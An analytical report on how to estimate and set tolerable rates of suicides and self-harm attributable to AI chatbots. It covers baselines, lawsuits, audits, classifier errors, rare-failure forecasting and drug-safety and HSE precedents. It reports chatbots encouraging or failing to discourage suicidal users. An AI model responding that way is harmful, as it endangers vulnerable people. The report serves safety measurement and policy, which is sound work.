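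Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that nobody understands suicide well enough to blame a chatbot for a death. It cites a literature review in which about half of those who died had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month, and adds that there is no evidence their hopelessness would have vanished without the chatbot. The first point is a good reason to distrust confident claims about any one death. But the second sets too high a bar, because a death is attributable to the assistant if the person would have lived through that day without it, even if they had still felt hopeless. Our poor understanding of what causes suicide also makes it just as hard to show that a bad reply was harmless, and the article accepts that some conversations could make a crisis worse.

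### Without the assistant, compared with what

The definition of an attributable death doesn't specify what would have replaced the assistant, which can determine whether the assistant counts as causing deaths or preventing them. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 people in crisis, ten would die within a year if they had nobody to talk to, nine if they talked to an assistant and seven if they saw a good therapist. The assistant then results in one fewer death than having nobody to talk to, but two more than seeing the therapist.

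#### No assistant

This baseline best fits the everyday meaning of "caused by the assistant", but people without an assistant rarely do nothing. Some would ring a friend, some would search the web, and some would sit alone with their thoughts. The right comparison is the mix of things they would have done, which is hard to find out. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety how likely they were to turn to chatbots, friends, professionals or anonymous online sources. A much larger survey of this kind would help, although people's intentions on an ordinary day may differ from what they do in a crisis.

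#### A search engine

For many users, a search engine is probably the most realistic single alternative to an assistant. Michel (2025) writes in *ChatGPT and suicide* that thousands of people at risk don't seek professional help, but most of them search the internet for information and advice. They can search anonymously and without fear of stigma, and people often confide in chatbots for the same reasons.

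Under this baseline, a dangerous fact that the user could have found just as quickly elsewhere would add little to the risk. But an assistant can do things a page of search results can't, such as responding for hours to one person's situation. This could make it more helpful or more harmful, and comparing only the information each provides would miss both effects.

#### A crisis line or a therapist

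Freedenthal thinks developers should compare chatbots with human professionals, not with perfection. This is a sensible standard for judging the quality of a reply, but it has two problems as a baseline for counting deaths.

Many users would never have reached a professional, even without the assistant. *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* (Omary and Huddleston, 2026), an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that roughly half of Americans with a diagnosable mental health condition never seek professional help. Attributing to the assistant every death that a therapist would have prevented assumes that these people would otherwise have seen a therapist.

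The other is that nobody knows how many deaths the human services prevent. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, written by staff of Crisis Text Line, a text-based crisis service, finds that such services reduce short-term distress and that young people consider them helpful. But it finds insufficient evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also describes interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one.

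#### The previous model

The easiest comparison for developers is between a model and its earlier version, because they can run both on the same tests or give them to similar users. OpenAI's estimated 65% fall in non-compliant replies is one example. This comparison can show whether a change improved replies, and developers should make it before a release.

Using the previous model as the only baseline, though, would let total risk creep upwards. Suppose a developer may release any model whose relative risk is no more than 0.1% above that of the one before. Each release at that limit would add about 72 deaths a year in the illustration, too few for anyone to notice. After ten such releases, the relative risk would be about 1.01 times its original level and there would be about 720 more deaths a year, even though every release had passed. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this problem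 "biocreep".

Test scores can already look better or worse depending on which model they are compared with. When Stamatis and colleagues ran the prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, GPT-5.2 looked like a clear improvement on GPT-5.1, but it gave harmful responses more than twice as often as the original GPT-5.

Conventional risk management avoids this by setting the standard in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later judges the risk against them. A developer could do the same by keeping one old model as a permanent reference and comparing every new model with it as well as with the last one. This would still leave out growth in the number of users, since deaths double if the number of users doubles and the rate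 per user stays the same.

### What national trends can exclude

Omary and Huddleston argue that if chatbots were a meaningful driver of adolescent suicide, suicide rates should have risen as chatbot use grew. They use this argument against the GUARD Act, a US bill that would bar minors from "companion" chatbots. They point out that the American suicide rate began climbing around 2000, long before chatbots, then levelled off and fell slightly after 2018 while generative AI was spreading.

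The recent numbers show no surge. Those up to 2023 are from Garnett and Zehner, and the last two are from *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026). The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise slightly.

| Year | US suicides | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48,344 | +1,171 |
| 2019 | 47,511 | −833 |
| 2020 | 45,979 | −1,532 |
| 2021 | 48,183 | +2,204 |
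| 2022 | 49,476 | +1,293 |
| 2023 | 49,316 | −160 |
| 2024 | 48,824 | −492 |
| 2025 | 48,789 | −35 |

An increase of less than about 2,600 deaths a year, or 5% of the national total, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in these figures. From 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, the yearly average was about 47,900 deaths. The standard deviation, or how far single years typically stray from the average, was about 1,300. As a rule of thumb, a year stands out only if it differs from the average by at least two standard deviations. The three years since then were all slightly above the average but within that range.

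Converting this to a relative risk requires the number of American users. Insel supposes that 16 to 18% of ChatGPT's 800 million users may be American, or about 136 million people. At 14 per 100,000, about 19,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. An extra 2,600 deaths would then require a relative risk of about 1.14. A relative risk of 1.01 would add only 190 deaths, and one of 1.05 would add 950. Both are smaller than some year-to-year changes in the total before ChatGPT existed.

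On these rough figures, the trend is evidence against an increase in risk of about 14% or more among users, but a much smaller increase could easily go undetected. A 14% increase among users worldwide would mean nearly 10,000 more deaths a year. Omary and Huddleston are right that chatbots have not produced a visible national wave of suicides, but a tolerable rate would have to account for effects far too small to show up in these statistics.

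Even the 14% assumes that nothing else changed, which is false. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026), an analysis by a health policy organisation, lists several things that could have moved the total:

- The 988 crisis line opened nationally in July 2022 and had received more than 19 million calls, texts and chats by October 2025.
- The pandemic receded.
- Firearm suicides rose to a record in 2024 while suicides by other means fell.
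- Officials may have recorded some suicides as accidental overdoses.

If the first two had prevented 3,000 deaths a year and chatbots had caused 2,500, the total would still have fallen.

Omary and Huddleston have better evidence for teenagers, who are the subject of the bill. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, a CDC analysis, found that such visits made up a 20.8% smaller share of emergency visits among 12- to 17-year-olds in 2025 than in 2021. A large rise in attempts caused by chatbots would be hard to reconcile with that drop, though 2021 may be a misleading starting point because it was a pandemic year. The share rose among adults aged 26 and over. Suicide deaths among Americans aged 10 to 24 fell from 6,488 in 2022 to 6,417 in 2023, but the total could have fallen even if chatbots caused 50 of the 2023 deaths.

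If assistants save lives, as Omary and Huddleston suggest, national suicide totals are as unlikely to reveal that benefit as they are to reveal harm. Spain recorded 4,227 suicides in 2022 and 3,808 in 2025, according to Euronews' *World Suicide Prevention Day* (2026). This fall of about 10% coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, but that alone isn't enough to credit chatbots with the 419 fewer deaths.

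### Evidence that assistants save lives

The most often cited figure comes from a survey of just over 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them, about 3%, said the chatbot had kept them from suicide. Omary, Huddleston and Freedenthal all stress that the users brought this up unprompted, while answering other questions, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

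The number of lives saved is probably much smaller than 30. In the CDC figures for 2024, about 45 adults attempted suicide for every person who died. If all 30 users would otherwise have made an attempt, and their attempts had been as likely as the average to be fatal, fewer than one of them would have died. Preventing an attempt is still very valuable, and each one prevented would count as a self-harm outcome avoided if it would have caused an injury. But setting a tolerable rate of deaths requires an estimate of the deaths prevented.

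Surveys like this can't reach anyone who died, and they may miss people who stopped using the chatbot because it harmed them. The users were also judging what would have happened without the chatbot, which neither they nor a bereaved family can observe. Replika is a companion app, so the result may not apply to general-purpose assistants.

Other evidence of benefit has similar weaknesses. Freedenthal collects accounts from people who credit ChatGPT with keeping them alive, including a woman who told the Boston Globe that it had done so several times. In a survey of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general chatbot, two thirds felt that it had improved their mental health or well-being and 2.9% answered no. At least some of these people are probably right, but their accounts can't show how many deaths assistants prevent, or whether assistants prevent more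 deaths than they cause.

### A study that found no effect on depression

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, tried to adjust for the differences between users and non-users. A randomised trial assigns AI use by chance, so the groups start out alike. An emulated trial imitates this with survey data by giving some respondents more weight than others, so that frequent users and others resemble each other at the start.

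The researchers began with 19,099 American adults surveyed between June 2024 and January 2025, of whom 15% used generative AI several times a week or more. At follow-up, they compared scores on a standard depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The data are compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

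This is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use doesn't make the average American adult much more depressed. It also makes it more plausible that daily use and depression were linked in the earlier survey partly because depressed people use AI more. But only 16.3% of participants returned for the follow-up, and those who had become severely depressed may have been least likely to return.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 1% of frequent users had become ten points worse and the rest had not changed, the average would have moved by only 0.1 points, well within the interval. Perlis and colleagues say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people. They also didn't measure suicides. At the national rate, the expected number among the 3,109 people who returned is less than one a year.

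### Health records and the missing cohort study

The closest thing to a study of self-harm in medical records is a Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the search found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. Six of these cases concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Other patients seemed to benefit, for example by using chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

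The study's figure of 38 in 54,000 is not a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the records will have missed many cases, and the study's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg". But some of the 38 might have got worse without a chatbot. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say it doesn't document a direct causal link.

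Other work from 2026 leaves the same gap. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed someone's mental health. The reports were voluntary, so the study could describe the kinds of harm but not determine how common they were or whether chatbots had caused them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles, mostly conceptual papers, tests of chatbot replies to invented cases, and studies correlating chatbot use with symptoms. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, published in August 2026, found no studies that had tracked suicide risk in young chatbot users over time.

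As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have linked records of who used an assistant to records of self-harm or death, and compared users with similar people who did not use it. Developers hold the usage records, while health systems and governments hold the records of self-harm and death, so someone would have to combine them without exposing what people had said in private. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found no directly relevant and comprehensive data even on exposure.

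Developers could avoid comparing users with non-users, who differ in other ways, by releasing a new model to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. Any difference in self-harm between the halves, beyond what chance would produce, would be due to the model. But this would compare the new model only with the old one, not with having no assistant, and there might be too few deaths in those weeks to detect a small effect, even among hundreds of millions of people.

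## Estimating a rare rate from few known cases

Without a study that links assistant use to deaths, most public evidence about them comes from lawsuits and the news. By early December 2026, families had alleged in court that AI chatbots contributed to at least 11 suicides. Eight of these deaths appear in suits against OpenAI, two in suits against the companion chatbot company Character.AI, and one in a suit against Google over Gemini. This count excludes cases in which a user killed someone else before dying by suicide.

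The OpenAI total begins with Adam Raine. Ortutay (2025), in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, reported seven more suits filed on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. A man's mother sued in January 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another mother's June suit over her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a suit in October over the death of a 15-year-old boy.

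The number of alleged suicides is probably higher than 11, because reporters don't describe every complaint. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. The seven suits from November 2025 and the three that Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026 concern five people who died by suicide and five living plaintiffs. If half of all 33 suits concerned suicides, they would allege 16 or 17, but ten suits are a poor basis for that estimate.

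The number of lawsuits is a poor substitute for the number of deaths. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims and its collection of children's data, among other things (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Including those suits would inflate the death count. Some of the deaths alleged in lawsuits aren't self-harm outcomes either. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* concerns a woman whose parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures.

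These claims remain allegations. According to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The 11 deaths are therefore a minimum count of deaths associated with chatbots, but fewer may be attributable to them.

The number of known cases is only a minimum, and dividing it by the number of users doesn't give the true rate, because nobody knows what share of cases comes to light. For example, 11 known cases would mean 22 in all if half came to light, and 1,100 if one in a hundred did.

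### How cases come to light

A death usually becomes a lawsuit only if someone finds the conversations, connects them with the death, is willing to discuss both in public, and gets a lawyer. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm with several such cases, says on its website that people may have a claim if a chatbot harmed them or a loved one. Such publicity probably leads more families to look through a relative's chats, so the number of known cases can rise even if the risk stays the same.

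This makes the growth in suits hard to interpret. In November 2025, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 13 product liability suits against AI companies, eight of them against OpenAI. A year later, there were 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. This roughly fourfold increase does not show that the danger per user rose, even though ChatGPT's audience grew far less in that time.

Delays before cases become known also distort the count. The family of a 13-year-old girl who died in November 2023 sued Character.AI almost two years later, and the 15-year-old boy's family sued about six months after he died. The most recent year will therefore tend to look safer than it was.

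Many cases will never become public. Some people delete their chats or live alone, and some families have no access to the account or don't want a public dispute. Nonfatal injuries are much less likely than deaths to reach a court or a newspaper.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) identified 71 press articles from the four months ending in January 2026, which described 36 separate cases. American outlets published 48 of the articles and Canadian outlets published 13. The search covered only English and French, so a death in Brazil or Indonesia had little chance of appearing.

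Of the 61 articles in which the researchers could code the severity of the outcome, 35 reported suicide and 12 reported psychiatric hospitalisation. Among American adults, suicide attempts outnumber deaths by about 45 to one, so the press evidently favours fatal cases. Some deaths were covered in several articles, so 35 is not the number of people who died. The evidence behind the articles was also thin, since 34 of the 61 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents.

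Incident databases inherit these problems because they collect news reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports a search of two of them for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor returned eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general news stories left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

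Their automated count found between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm in those 12 entries, compared with two the year before. Nearly all of the increase came from one entry on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and another on an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms. A company that published nothing would have avoided the first entry, so a regulator who ranked developers by such counts would penalise disclosure.

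Epidemiologists can sometimes use the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose one database contains 12 deaths, another contains ten, and eight appear in both. The first list then holds 80% of the second list's deaths. If it also holds 80% of all deaths, there are 15 in total. But this assumes that the lists find cases independently. Two databases that both depend on newspapers will miss the deaths that newspapers don't report, so they could overlap this much even if the true total were 1,500.

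### What zero or a few failures can show

A planned audit avoids much of this, because the auditor chooses which conversations to examine and knows how many there were. The auditor can then put an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, even after finding no failures.

Suppose an auditor checks *n* conversations, each with the same small probability *p* of containing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*). The latter is the Poisson distribution's probability of no events when one expects *np* of them. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a result this lucky would occur only 5% of the time:

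e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor finds no failures in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three.

The audit of Ash, one of the largest of its kind, found no missed suicide risk among 800 flagged conversations. That result is compatible with a failure rate as high as the upper bound of 3/800, or about 0.37%. If a general-purpose assistant failed at exactly that rate, and 1.2 million people a week showed it signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would fail about 4,500 of them every week.

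At most 536 of the 800 conversations really involved suicide or self-injury. Using 536 as the denominator is more suitable and raises the bound to 0.56%, or about 6,700 people a week. Some of the 536 concerned self-injury without suicidal intent, so fewer could have contained a missed suicide risk, and the bound is higher still.

For a few failures, the method is the same. One looks for the expected number of events at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few:

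| Failures found | Upper bound on the expected number | Upper bound on the rate in 800 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.59% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.79% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.97% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.31% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 2.12% |

For the audit's three missed cases of self-injury, the upper bound is about 1.4% of the 536 conversations.

These calculations allow only for chance and assume that the auditor would notice every failure, which is doubtful here. The stricter filter Stamatis and colleagues used for the second half of the sample flagged 224 conversations, compared with 576 in the first half. All three misses came from the first half. The system may have improved between September and December 2025, or the stricter filter may have hidden similar misses. If the filter let through only half the failures, the true upper bound would be about twice as high.

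The independence assumption can also fail. If a model handles one kind of conversation badly, its failures will cluster there, and an audit that happens to include none of those conversations will underestimate the failure rate. Evidence from an old model is also less relevant to a new one, so a developer that updates its assistant every month may never accumulate enough conversations for a tight bound.

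To show with 95% confidence that an assistant fails in fewer than one at-risk conversation in 100,000, an auditor would have to check 300,000 such conversations and find no failures. Having two psychologists each spend five minutes on every conversation would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Automated graders could do it much faster, but they also make mistakes.

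Death rates are even harder to estimate. Suppose researchers followed 10,000 ordinary users for a year and none died by suicide. The upper bound on the annual rate would be 30 deaths per 100,000, more than three times the world rate. At the world rate, a group of that size would have about one death a year, so we would learn almost nothing from seeing none.

### False alarms and reported prevalence

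Most published figures about users at risk come from automated classifiers. When signs of suicidal thoughts are rare, even a very good classifier can give a wrong estimate of their prevalence, the share of messages that actually contain them. Sensitivity is the share of those messages that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of all other messages that it does not flag.

Take a prevalence of 0.05%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million messages would contain 500 with real signs of risk, of which the classifier would catch 450. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,500 others. Only 450 of the 1,450 flags, or 31%, would be correct. If the developer simply reported the share of messages flagged, it would announce a prevalence of 0.145%, almost three times the truth. (The resemblance to OpenAI's 0.15% is a coincidence, since that is a share of users.)

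The result depends mostly on specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms per million messages | Share of flags that are correct | Reported prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 100 | 82% | 0.055% |
| 99.95% | 500 | 47% | 0.095% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 31% | 0.145% |
| 99.8% | 2,000 | 18% | 0.245% |

The true prevalence is 0.05% in every row. By contrast, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would lower the reported figure only from 0.145% to 0.140%. OpenAI's warning that small differences in measurement can greatly change its numbers is therefore worth taking seriously.

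False alarms can also hide real changes. If the true prevalence halved, the reported figure in this example would fall only from 0.145% to about 0.122%. Two developers with equally distressed users could report very different figures because their classifiers differ.

There is a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (reported prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

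In the example, this is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which recovers the true prevalence of 0.05%. The correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. Suppose the developer assumes 99.9%. If the specificity were really 99.85%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.106%, about double the true value. If it were really 99.95%, the corrected prevalence would be slightly below zero.

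Measuring a specificity of about 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points would take roughly 400,000 harmless messages with reliable human labels. Even then, the margin of error would be about a fifth of the prevalence in this example.

It is usually cheaper to have clinicians read a random sample of the flagged messages and a separate random sample of the rest. The first sample gives a direct estimate of the share of flags that are correct. The second gives a less precise estimate of how much the classifier misses. If clinicians read 10,000 unflagged messages and found no risk in any of them, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on the rate of risk among unflagged messages at 0.03%, which is more than half the prevalence the developer is trying to measure.

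The same arithmetic applies when an automated grader looks for bad replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a real failure and the grader wrongly fails one good reply in 100, about ten of every 11 reported failures will be the grader's mistakes. A regulatory limit on the reported failure rate would therefore mainly limit the grader's errors rather than the assistant's.

### An estimate of millions of bad responses

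*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* contains the most explicit attempt to estimate these failures nationally. The estimate is of the number of conversations per year in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encourages or fails to discourage them. No source gives this number directly, so the estimate combines several partial sources.

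1. They took reported figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the missing months along straight lines.
2. They assumed that about 18% of these users were American.
3. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
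4. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every week and every chatbot, treating each user at risk as one conversation. The totals were about 4 million at-risk conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. They estimated the share of bad responses from OpenAI's published test results: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

Multiplying the last two steps month by month gave about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7 while at-risk conversations tripled, as the estimated failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers use "mitigating" to describe this pattern, in which each conversation becomes safer but total harm grows because many more people are exposed.

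They also checked how easily errors could change the verdict. They assumed each estimate of bad responses could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. Across repeated random draws within those ranges, the pattern was "mitigating" in 58.6% of draws and too unclear to classify in 31.6%. In the other 9.8%, the failure rate was rising as well.

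The main weakness is the fifth step, which applies failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests to ordinary use, despite OpenAI's warning against doing so. If the real failure rate had been a tenth of the test rate throughout, there would have been 240,000 bad responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The study assumes a failure rate of 8% for the last three months of 2025. In the earlier illustration, where one at-risk conversation in 20 was as hard as the test, the overall rate was about 0.5%, which is 15 times lower. Allowing for a factor-of-two error is far from enough to cover that difference.

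As the researchers argue, the trend is more robust than the totals, because an error that scales both years' totals by the same factor cancels out when one is divided by the other. But the factor would differ between years if an update mainly improved responses in the hard conversations that OpenAI tests. The failure rate in ordinary conversations would then have fallen by less than the study assumes, and total harm would have grown faster than estimated.

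Several other steps could push the totals in either direction:

- OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the study's question includes anyone seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The true number of conversations is probably higher.
- Not every reply that OpenAI graded as undesired fails to discourage self-harm, so counting them all exaggerates the harm.
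- A failure rate per reply is not a failure rate per conversation. If 1% of replies were bad and a conversation contained 50 replies, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one bad reply.
- The 60% for early 2024 describes a period for which OpenAI had published no results, as the researchers acknowledge, and the 0.15% from October 2025 may not hold for 2024 or for other companies' chatbots.

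The researchers rate their confidence as medium. That seems fair for the claim that exposure grew quickly, and possibly for the claim that the failure rate fell. It seems too generous for the 2.4 million and 4 million, which could easily be ten times too high, so a regulator couldn't use either as a starting point for a limit. The study does show that a developer could remove the weakest step by publishing one more figure, the failure rate in a random sample of real at-risk conversations.

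### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer wants to know the failure rate before it releases a model, when there are no real conversations to sample yet. It might run 10,000 test conversations, but the model will soon have billions, and some failures will be too rare to show up in the test.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes a way to extrapolate from a test to a larger number of requests. A model's replies are partly random, so one request may produce a harmful reply once in ten attempts and another once in a million. The researchers estimate this probability for each request in a test and look at the highest values. They found that the highest probability grows predictably with the number of requests, and could forecast it for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

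The calculation uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima such as record floods. It first converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the worst requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The calculation then extends that line to the number of requests expected after release.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test requests has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful reply, which gives it a score of about −2.63. If, based on the line, the highest score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, it would be about −1.13 among a million requests, which corresponds to a probability of nearly 5%. A test could therefore produce no harmful replies even though some users would have about that chance of getting one after release.

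The method addresses a gap in ordinary testing, but it would need more work before anyone could use it to set a tolerable rate of self-harm. The researchers tried it on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, not on responses to suicidal users. It also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. If the test includes no requests from teenagers who describe their plans in slang, extrapolating from the results won't show how the model responds to them.

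Conversation length also complicates these estimates. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that newer tests often use five exchanges, while harmful spirals may run to hundreds over days or weeks. They recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations and estimating how many exchanges usually pass before the first sign of danger. They cite an OpenAI test with up to 40 exchanges in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 did worse as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed fairly stable. A forecast from the opening exchanges would have been much too optimistic for the August version and about right for the October one.

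Anthropic has since released two tools that automate parts of this work. According to Morrin and colleagues, Petri helps testers discover ways a model fails, and Bloom measures how often a known failure occurs. Such tools can generate far more hard cases than clinicians could write. But to estimate how often a failure happens in real life, testers still have to combine its rate in generated conversations with how often such conversations actually occur.

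Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a related approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Their best method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and weights each one to correct for the over-selection. In small models it beat ordinary random sampling. The researchers could calculate the weights because they had defined the distribution of inputs. To use the method for suicidal users, a developer would have to estimate the weights from real traffic, which brings back the problems with classifiers.

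### How drug safety resolved a similar question

Drug regulators often start with a few alarming cases and no denominator. In July 2023, for example, the European Medicines Agency began reviewing GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide after reports from Iceland of suicidal thoughts and self-injury. Millions of people take these drugs for diabetes or weight loss, and authorities were soon examining about 150 reports. The reports justified investigating, but nobody could say how many of the patients would have had such thoughts without the drug.

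Schoretsanitis and colleagues (2024) used the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects to compare reports about semaglutide with reports about other drugs. The odds that a report mentioned suicidal thoughts were 1.45 times as high for semaglutide. This method does not require knowing how many patients took each drug, but publicity can distort it, since doctors who have read about a possible side effect are more likely to report it.

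Researchers then turned to health records, which showed who had taken the drugs and what happened to them. Wang and colleagues (2024) studied about 240,000 American patients with overweight or obesity who had received semaglutide or another weight-loss drug. Over six months, 0.11% of the semaglutide group had a first record of suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.43% of the others. This was the opposite of what the reports had suggested, though patients on different drugs may differ in ways the records don't capture.

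Ueda and colleagues (2024) followed nearly 300,000 people in Sweden and Denmark who had started either a GLP-1 drug or a different type of diabetes drug. They found 77 suicides in the first group and 71 in the second. After adjustment, the relative risk was 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.88. Even with national registers and years of follow-up, they couldn't rule out an increase as large as 88%.

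Randomised trials provided the strongest evidence on whether GLP-1 drugs cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The US Food and Drug Administration pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials, covering nearly 108,000 patients, and found no increase in either. In January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the labels of the versions sold for weight loss. The European Medicines Agency had concluded in April 2024 that the evidence didn't support a causal link.

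The American decision came about two and a half years after the first reports, without proof that the risk was zero. Several important weight-loss trials had excluded people with serious recent psychiatric illness, who might be the most vulnerable. Regulators judged a sizeable effect unlikely from several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. If they had treated the 150 reports as a rate, or assumed that a lack of proof of harm meant the drugs were safe, they would have had no good reason to do further research.

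### What chatbot data would permit

Better case reports are possible now. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians file short reports of episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to, and that patients be able to donate their chat transcripts. This would reach people whom journalists and lawyers never hear about, but only those who see a clinician. Patients who donate transcripts may also differ from those who prefer to keep their chats private. To compare chatbots by the share of their reports that concern suicide, researchers would also need one database that accepts every kind of complaint about all of them.

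Morrin and colleagues suggest that a cohort study follow hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm events, and keep identifying details separate from the conversations. Measuring exposure to a chatbot is the difficult part. A prescription shows which drug a patient received and when, but someone may use three chatbots, share an account, or switch models without noticing.

Trials could compare versions of an assistant. Morrin and colleagues mention supervised experiments with different degrees of flattery or different ways of ending a conversation, in which researchers would measure effects such as distress, certainty and sleep. These would show whether a design makes people feel or behave worse in the short run. Measuring deaths would take far larger groups. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference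 in suicides within a year, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

| True relative risk | Ordinary users (9 deaths per 100,000 a year) | People with a suicide plan (1,000 per 100,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 260,000 | 2,400 |
| 1.1 | 18 million | 165,000 |
| 1.01 | 1.75 billion | 16 million |

The second column of deaths uses the rough ceiling of 1% a year for people who have made a plan. If their real risk is a tenth of that, the groups would have to be about ten times as large. Even then, a developer with more than a million such users a week could in principle detect a 10% difference between two versions, if it could find out who had died. It couldn't detect a 1% difference among ordinary users, because too few people use assistants.

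Non-fatal self-harm is a more practical outcome for such a study than death. If ordinary users attempt suicide at the same rate as American adults, the study would need about 200,000 of them in each group to detect a 10% difference in attempts, compared with 18 million for deaths. The real study would have to be larger because hospital records miss attempts that never lead to treatment, but several assistants already have enough users for it.

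## What other fields mean by tolerable risk

Even with a precise count of the deaths an assistant causes, someone still has to judge how many are too many. Regulators have had to make that judgement for factories, nuclear plants, vehicles and medicines. For 800 million users, their strictest rule would allow 72 attributable deaths a year and their loosest 80,000. The limits differ largely because regulators set them for people in very different situations.

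### The British scheme

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, did much to give "tolerable" a technical meaning. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) after Sir Frank Layfield, in his report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that it issue guidelines on tolerable risk for the public and Parliament to respond to. In the 1992 revision, tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is.

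HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the scheme to work risks in general and divides them into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Change or stop the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
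| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

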